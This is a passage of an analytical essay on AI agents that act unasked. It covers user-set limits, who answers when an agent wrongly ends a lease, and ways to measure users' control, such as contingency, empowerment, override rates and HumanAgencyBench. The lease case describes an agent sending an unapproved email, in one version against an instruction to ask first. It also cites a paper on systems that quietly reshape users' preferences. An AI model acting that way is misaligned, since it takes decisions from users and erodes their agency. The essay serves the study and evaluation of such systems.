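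The agenda has to cover more than individual actions. Baum and colleagues distinguish proximal reasons, such as wanting to send this draft now, from distal ones, such as wanting to treat collaborators well. A human secretary learns many distal reasons through training and years in the same office, and the employer can check in conversation that the secretary understands them. An AI agent may not learn them this way, so the user has to state them. A useful rule for the research leader might be that the agent never declines a student twice in a row without telling her.

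This proposal answers part of the worry about initiative. A user who writes an agenda and revises it every month keeps taking the initiative, even though the agent starts the individual tasks, whereas the thermostat's owner delegated only once. The user also controls the agent's power to interfere, so that power is not domination in Pettit's sense.

Most people will accept the default settings instead of writing an agenda, so the agent's maker will set the boundaries. Even careful users cannot foresee every case, and Baum and colleagues discuss the risk that rules written in advance give only an illusion of control. A short list of firm limits that the user understands is probably more useful than a long document that nobody rereads.

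The firmest limits hold even if the agent disobeys. A dot doing unrequested research cannot send a message because its research tools cannot send one. Muse can propose an action, but Axios reports that a separate system called Sentinel decides whether to allow it, block it or send it to the user. If Yue's agent had only been able to read her inbox, forgetting her instruction would have done no harm. Outsiders can also impose limits, as Amazon did when it blocked Muse from shopping on its site.

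### Who answers for what the user never requested

Suppose Priya's agent reads that her lease is about to renew, finds that she once complained about the flat, and emails her landlord to end the lease, though she never asked it to. Who is responsible depends largely on what she had allowed the agent to do.

If she saw the email and approved it, she is responsible for it even though the agent took the initiative, because she could have stopped it with one tap. A writer who accepts a suggested sentence is responsible for it for the same reason. The case is different if the preview was misleading, for example if it described the email as a reply about the lease without mentioning that it gave notice.

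If Priya had allowed the agent to send routine emails without asking, she accepted the risk of ordinary slips, such as a wrong date. But an email ending a lease is not routine. If the maker's software classified it as low-risk, the maker made the more serious mistake, and Priya's general permission does not excuse that. If she had told the agent to ask before sending anything and it sent the email anyway, the maker is to blame, unless she had been warned of the fault and kept using the agent.

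In all three versions, the landlord will reasonably turn to Priya. Baum and colleagues defend strict moral answerability, the view that the person who deploys an agent has to answer for what it does even when they are not at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Priya would owe the landlord an explanation and a prompt correction. It does not follow that she deserves blame or should bear the cost. If the agent ignored her instructions, she has a good claim against the maker.

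The idea of an earlier opportunity is convincing only if the user really had one. A user who could have required approval for all outgoing email did, but one whose agent lacked or hid that setting could do little except not use the agent. Baum and colleagues also distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, and hold that responsibility lies in a different place for each. If Priya never thought to mention her lease, that is plausibly a failure of specification. An agent that breaks a clear rule fails in compliance, and a user who ignores its activity record for a month fails in inspection.

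Requiring a face scan prevents unwanted purchases, but the scan is also good evidence that the user authorised the payment, which may make it harder to dispute a purchase the user approved without reading. Elish's warning about people who take the blame for machines they barely control applies here. A maker that sends its users 50 requests a day can predict that they will stop reading them, so it should not be able to use a scan as proof of a considered decision.

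The landlord did not agree to these settings and cannot see them. If the email included a note that an agent had written and sent it without being asked, he would have a reason to phone Priya before letting the flat to someone else, though the note would not settle who was to blame.

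## How responsiveness and loss of initiative are measured

An AI agent's records can show that Priya approved the email to her landlord, but not whether the agent would have done something different if she had wanted something else. To learn that, someone has to compare what happens when she wants something with what happens when she doesn't.

### Contingency

Psychologists make this kind of comparison with a number called contingency, or Δ*P*. In the standard version, which *Context and Time in Causal Learning* sets out, it is the probability of an outcome when a person acts minus its probability when they do not. If a machine acts first, the person may never get to act, so the comparison has to use what the person intends:

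$$\Delta P = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{intended}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{not intended})$$

A value of 1 means that the outcome happens if and only if the person intends it. At 0, their intention makes no difference, and at −1, they always get the opposite of what they intend.

The go/no-go experiment with muscle stimulation comes close to measuring this directly, because participants had to tap on a green light and keep still on a red one, and each colour came up equally often. If *g* is the share of green lights followed by a tap and *r* is the share of red lights followed by one, accuracy is the average of *g* and 1 − *r*. It follows that

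$$\Delta P = g - r = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

With the accuracies Tanaka and colleagues report, the device that always fired scores 2 × 0.504 − 1, or about 0.01. Myo-Action, which waits for the person's own muscle to activate, scores 0.78. The calculation assumes that people intended to do what the light signaled. Someone who misread a red light and tapped on purpose would lower the score even though the device did what they intended.

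A device could also get a perfect score without help from the person. If the experimenters wired a stimulator to the lights so that it fired only on green, a sleeping participant's finger would tap at the right times. A fair test therefore has to give people their instructions in a way the machine can't detect, perhaps through headphones.

Machines that predict from habit cause the same problem outside the laboratory. Suppose a learning thermostat heats the house on 95% of the evenings when its owner wants heat and on 10% of the others. Its contingency seems to be 0.95 − 0.10, or 0.85, but it may only be following her weekly routine. To test this, a researcher randomly picks 20 evenings when she would normally be home and asks her to stay out. The thermostat still heats the house on 18 of them. The contingency for changes of plan is therefore 0.95 − 0.90, or 0.05. This is the relevant figure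 for responsiveness because predictions from habit are least reliable when a person departs from the habit.

*Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* notes that researchers need to know and adjust how much control a person actually has, which is almost never possible outside the laboratory. When the machine's action hides what would otherwise have happened, as with police lists, researchers also need some randomly chosen cases in which the machine does nothing, so they can tell how much of a low contingency score is due to the machine. For example, an unconscious pilot has a contingency of zero with or without a system that pulls the aircraft up, so the system did not cause the low score.

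### Empowerment

Contingency covers one outcome at a time. Empowerment, a measure from information theory, covers everything a person could bring about from where they are:

$$E = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S') = \max_{p(a)} \left[ H(S') - H(S' \mid A) \right]$$

*A* is the person's action and *S′* is the situation that follows. *H* is uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The bracket is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about what follows, and the formula uses the mix of actions, *p*(*a*), that makes this reduction largest. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> of the number of different results.

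Suppose someone in a powered wheelchair is in a room divided into a three-by-three grid. On each move they can go one square up, down, left or right, or stay put.

| Situation | Squares they can be on after one move | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| In the centre | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| In the centre, but the chair refuses to go left or right | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| In the centre, but the chair always goes towards the door | 1 | 0 bits |

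The last chair removes all of the person's influence over the next move, even if they wanted to go to the door. In two moves, someone in the centre of the open room could reach any of the nine squares, which gives them 3.17 bits of influence. The figure is lower for a device that sometimes errs. Myo-Action gives its user about 0.5 to 0.6 bits of influence, out of a possible 1, over whether the finger taps, depending on how its errors divide between the two lights.

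The formula takes a maximum so that a rarely used option still counts. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of 100 actions, 99 of which do the same thing. Someone who picked among them at random would seem to have almost no influence (about 0.08 bits), but their empowerment is 1 bit, which correctly reflects their two distinct choices. *Empowerment* (2013) explains that in the original definition *S′* is what the person later senses, so an effect they can't perceive adds nothing.

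Engineers can give an assistive machine the goal of keeping a person's empowerment high. This is attractive because the machine doesn't need to guess what the person wants. For example, it could keep doors open without predicting which one the person will use. But raising the user's empowerment may lower a bystander's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that this happens when the assistant often chooses actions that do both, for example at a bottleneck it controls.

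Empowerment also counts influence that nobody wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and a board of seven switches unrelated to them. A robot can either let the switches work and block the goals, or disable the switches and allow access to the goals. Over three steps, the switches offer 3 × log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 9 bits of empowerment, while access to the goals offers only about 3.7. A robot that maximised empowerment would therefore let the switches work and block the goals.

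What Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call goal revelation matches responsiveness more closely. It measures how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. If events reveal the goal, the goal must have influenced them. But with two possible goals, an interface that always delivered the wrong one would reveal as much as one that always delivered the right one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore find that only a measure of attainment, the chance that people would reach each goal if they pursued it, can guarantee that people get what they want.

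An evaluator can calculate a minimum for goal revelation from the records of a working system. Let *P* be the share of sessions in which people get what they were after, *K* the average number of goals that a session satisfies, intended or not, and *N* the number of possible goals. Then *q* = *K*/*N* is the success rate that chance would produce, and

$$\text{revelation} \geq P \log_2 \frac{P}{q} + (1-P) \log_2 \frac{1-P}{1-q}$$

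Suppose there are four possible goals, each session satisfies one of them, and people get the one they wanted 90% of the time. Then *P* is 0.9, *q* is 0.25, and the minimum is 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. If people got the goal they wanted only 25% of the time, the minimum would be zero. If they never got it, the minimum would rise to 0.42 bits, so an evaluator must also check that *P* is above *q*. The method requires knowing what people wanted in each session, which usually means asking them.

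Empowerment and goal revelation can give different results even without useless switches or crossed wires. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 situations to compare, and the same situation scored best on both measures in only 57.8% of the environments.

### Getting what one wants from a shrinking list

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that a system can do everything a person intends and still leave them with less control over their life. In their account, a system rewarded for fulfilling people's preferences can succeed by changing those preferences as well as by satisfying them, and it can do this without lying, coercing anyone or seeking power. Each recommendation makes some choices more likely and removes others from consideration, until the person reliably wants what the system is good at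 providing.

Mitelut and colleagues ran simulations in which a truthful system recommended actions to a simple simulated person. Small chance differences early on grew into lasting biases. When the system could also affect the person's values, it changed their goals drastically, even though its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than others. They propose scoring the loss of agency separately from how well a system satisfies people, and setting fixed limits on its influence over their values.

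A developer could reply that people also intend to keep their options open, so a system that served their intentions would protect those options. Mitelut and colleagues answer that agency has to be a goal of its own, which seems right if the system can change what people want, because it could also weaken their wish for options. But their simulated people are far simpler than real ones, who get bored, talk to friends and sometimes do the opposite of what a machine suggests. The simulations show that people's options can narrow without bad intentions, but not that such systems converge on narrowing them, as the paper claims.

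Contingency and empowerment can both miss the problem. Suppose a man used to choose about equally often among ten restaurants. His agent suggests the ones he rated highest, and after a year he eats at only three. He gets a table whenever he wants one, so contingency is perfect. He could still ask for any of the ten, so his empowerment is still log<sub>2</sub> 10, or 3.3 bits. But the variety of his actual choices has shrunk from 3.3 bits to 1.6, if he visits the three equally often. He may simply have found his favourites. One way to check is to stop the suggestions for a month and see whether the variety returns.

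### Who begins, and what people can do alone

The simplest measure of initiative is the share of actions that the person begins, but the share alone can be misleading. Suppose a woman begins 30 errands a week, then gets an agent that begins another 60 she would not otherwise have done. Her share falls from 100% to 33%, although she still begins 30. If the agent instead took over 20 of her original 30 errands, her share would also fall to 33%, but she would have lost initiative to the agent. An evaluator therefore needs to count how many actions of each kind she begins before and after getting the agent.

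A manufacturer could also artificially raise the share of errands a user starts by having the agent prepare every errand and ask her to press "start". Errands that were the agent's idea would then be recorded as started by her. Counting who first raised each errand would prevent this, though that is harder to do when the agent's suggestion only prompts her to think of one.

Withdrawal tests measure what people do once the machine is gone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people in all. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, and some of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar that would give the answer on request. The researchers then removed it without warning and set everyone three more problems. Those who had used the sidebar version solved 57% of these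 problems and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

That comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, and people with the AI could pass this check by copying answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but only 6 of the 191 who had help, so weaker students were more likely to remain in the AI group. A second experiment tested everyone unaided beforehand. It also gave the people without AI a sidebar of worked examples, which was removed at the same point as the other group's AI.

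| Second experiment, final three problems | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|
| No AI available | 77% | 7% |
| AI available earlier, everyone | 71% | 10% |
| Used it mainly for answers | 65% | 13% |
| Used it for hints or explanations | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use it | 89% | 7% |

The overall fall in problems solved was smaller than before but still significant, while the rise in skipping was not significant. Both effects were concentrated among people who asked the AI for answers, but they chose to use it that way and may have differed from the others in motivation. Those who worked alone had also just practised on 11 problems, so part of the gap may reflect practice the others missed rather than ability they lost. Either would leave people solving fewer problems without the AI, but the remedies may differ. The AI in these experiments helped only on request, so they did not test the effect of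 withdrawing agents that start tasks unasked.

Skill loss takes longer to appear, so testing for it requires repeating an unaided test after months of use. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) collects evidence from several professions. Auditors who had mainly worked with decision-support software did worse at audit tasks than auditors with similar experience who had not. Finance professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers' data and about how to do tasks without help. Comparisons like these can't rule out that the people differed from the start, so a test before the system is introduced is very useful. Buijsman and colleagues add that some losses are harmless. A programmer who writes less code unaided but produces better software with AI may have given up little of value. Losing the ability to judge when the machine is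 wrong is more serious.

A withdrawal test can also reveal a gain, as it did after training with well-timed muscle stimulation.

### Low override rates

If users rarely cancel a machine's actions, its manufacturer may cite this as proof that they are content. Suppose three people each let an agent take 1,000 actions, and each person cancels 20 of them.

| | Ines | Tom | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions by the agent | 20 | 100 | 100 |
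| Wrong actions the person notices | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Actions the person cancels | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Share of wrong actions cancelled | 100% | 20% | 20% |

Ines, Tom and Lena override the agent at the same rate, but only Ines has the control that this rate seems to show. She checks everything the agent does and agrees with whatever she doesn't override. Tom trusts the agent and reads little of what it does. Lena sees every mistake but has found that cancelling takes more effort than putting up with the result.

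Some people in the go/no-go experiment gave up in this way when the stimulator fired regardless of what they wanted. Reliance on automated systems can have a similar effect over time. Buijsman and colleagues warn that it may leave people less confident about rejecting suggestions they should reject.

An evaluator can distinguish Ines from the other two by planting harmless mistakes and counting how many each person cancels. The evaluator can then distinguish Tom from Lena by asking whether they noticed the mistakes. The evaluator should also count how often people cancel correct actions, because someone who cancelled everything would catch every planted mistake without using any judgement.

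### Whether the feeling of control follows the fact

Asking people how much control they have would be much easier than measuring it, and their answers contain some information. *Investigating the sense of agency and its relation to subclinical traits* describes an experiment by Shanks and Dickinson in which pressing a button produced an outcome 85% of the time for every group. For some groups the outcome also happened often without a press, which lowered the contingency between press and outcome, and those groups rated their control differently.

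*Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency* found that how much control people feel also depends on how easily they choose what to do, even though this ease doesn't affect what their action achieves. The actual link between action and effect still mattered most. A machine that makes choosing easier might therefore raise its users' ratings of control a little without giving them any more control.

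The indirect alternative to ratings is intentional binding, which is based on how close together in time an action and its effect seem. If binding measured the same feeling as ratings, people with stronger binding should also tend to give higher ratings. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency*, tested this with 78 people who pressed a key to produce a tone. Correlations between binding and ratings in that task ranged from 0.08 to 0.17, and none was significant. Binding scores at different delays correlated at 0.41 to 0.72, so the weak agreement with ratings wasn't just due to noisy measurement. These results call for some caution because participants could hardly doubt that they had caused the tones, which left less for the ratings to detect.

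Later results are mixed. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* found no significant correlation between binding and reported agency, either among patients or among healthy people. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* found one in only one of six conditions, when people moved actively and the effect followed after 200 ms. *Supplementary Data for "Intentional binding coincides with explicit sense of agency"* (Imaizumi and Tanno, 2018) provides data from two experiments for a study whose title contradicts Dewey and Knoblich. The dispute continues, but measuring binding clearly can't replace asking people about their sense of agency.

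*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, October 2026) reports an experiment directly relevant to machines that act for people. Participants played a simple online game in which a character moved left or right to win or lose points. In some rounds, they chose the direction with an arrow key. In others, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. In both cases, the computer spoke the direction aloud and then the character moved. The analysis covered 47 people.

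| | Arrow key | Space bar |
|---|---|---|
| Contingency between the wanted and actual direction | 1 | 0 |
| Binding between the key press and the computer's voice | Yes | Yes |
| Binding between the voice and the character's movement | No | No |
| Did people judge that they had caused the movement? | Mostly yes | Mostly no |

The ratings followed the contingency, but binding did not. Binding may depend on a key press making *something* happen, which was true in both kinds of round. This weakens the case for using binding to check whether an implant does what its user wants. Didion and colleagues conclude that designers who want people to take responsibility for a computer's actions can't rely on an instinctive feeling of agency, and should prompt them to reflect on what they caused. The participants worked unsupervised at home. The delays were all under a second, so the result may not extend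 to an agent that acts hours later.

### HumanAgencyBench

Testing people is slow and expensive, so *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests how AI models reply to simulated users. It has 500 test messages for each of six behaviours. The table gives the average score of 25 models.

| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Asks for crucial information the user left out | 24.2% |
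| Avoid Value Manipulation | Respects an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, even at the cost of money | 42.1% |
| Correct Misinformation | Points out a false statement without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Leaves a decision such as quitting a job to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage Learning | Guides a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

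One language model wrote the test messages, and another, OpenAI's o3, scores the replies. Each reply starts with 10 points and loses some for each fault. In one message, a simulated student asks for help understanding a statistics problem but doesn't want a direct explanation. Claude 3 Haiku explained it anyway and asked no guiding questions. Its deductions came to more than 10 points, so it scored 0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested an experiment the student could try and scored 10.

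Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. Newer models were not consistently better. The latest models tested asked far more clarifying questions, but Anthropic's scores for social boundaries fell from about 90% for Claude 3.5 models to between 12% and 24% for Claude 4. All 25 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not describe current models.

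To check o3's marking, Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people assess 900 replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, o3 agreed with the average human score at 0.58, while individual people agreed with the average of the others at 0.32. The model is a reasonable substitute for the average of many people's scores, but the low agreement among people also shows how much they disagree about what supports agency. For example, some would say that an adult who wants a chatbot as a companion should be able to have one.

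The benchmark scores what models write and doesn't measure how their replies affect the people who read them. Each test covers a single reply, so the benchmark can't detect dependence that builds up over months. The benchmark's concept of agency is also broader than initiative, since a model gains points for correcting a mistake nobody asked it to look for. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against using the scores as a target or to rank models.

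### What an evaluator should collect

Every measure has a weakness that a manufacturer could exploit or an evaluator could overlook.

| Measure | What it detects | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Contingency | Whether the person's intention changes the outcome | The machine detects the instruction or follows a routine |
| Empowerment | How many different results the person could produce | It counts results nobody wants |
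| Attainment | Whether people would reach the goals they pursue | The evaluator may leave out goals the machine blocks |
| Variety of choices | Whether people choose from a shrinking range | Settled tastes look like narrowing |
| Actions the person begins | Whether initiative is moving to the machine | Extra tasks lower the share; "start" buttons raise it |
| Withdrawal and retention tests | What people can do unaided | Missed practice can look like lost skill |
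| Override rate | How often people refuse | Agreement, trust and giving up look the same |
| Ratings of agency | How much control people believe they have | Easy choices and good results raise them |
| Intentional binding | A perceived link between an action and its effect | It can be the same whether or not people chose the effect |
| HumanAgencyBench | How a model replies to simulated users | It involves no real users and only single replies |

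For a system that acts before a person does, a minimum set would be:

1. Contingency when people change their minds at random moments, with separate figures for unwanted actions and for wanted actions that fail to happen. The evaluator should repeat the test with the machine off.
2. The share of planted mistakes that people cancel in time, the share they notice but let pass, and the share of correct actions they cancel.
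3. The number of actions of each kind that people begin, and the variety of what they choose, before and after they get the machine.
4. Unaided performance before they start, when the machine is withdrawn, and again some months later, compared with similar people who never had it.
5. A rating of control after both right and wrong actions, to compare with the contingency. High ratings alongside a low contingency would mean that people feel in control of something they cannot change.

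The evaluator would have to run the first two tests on emergency brakes and similar systems in a simulator or on a closed track, because randomly disabling them on a public road could kill someone.
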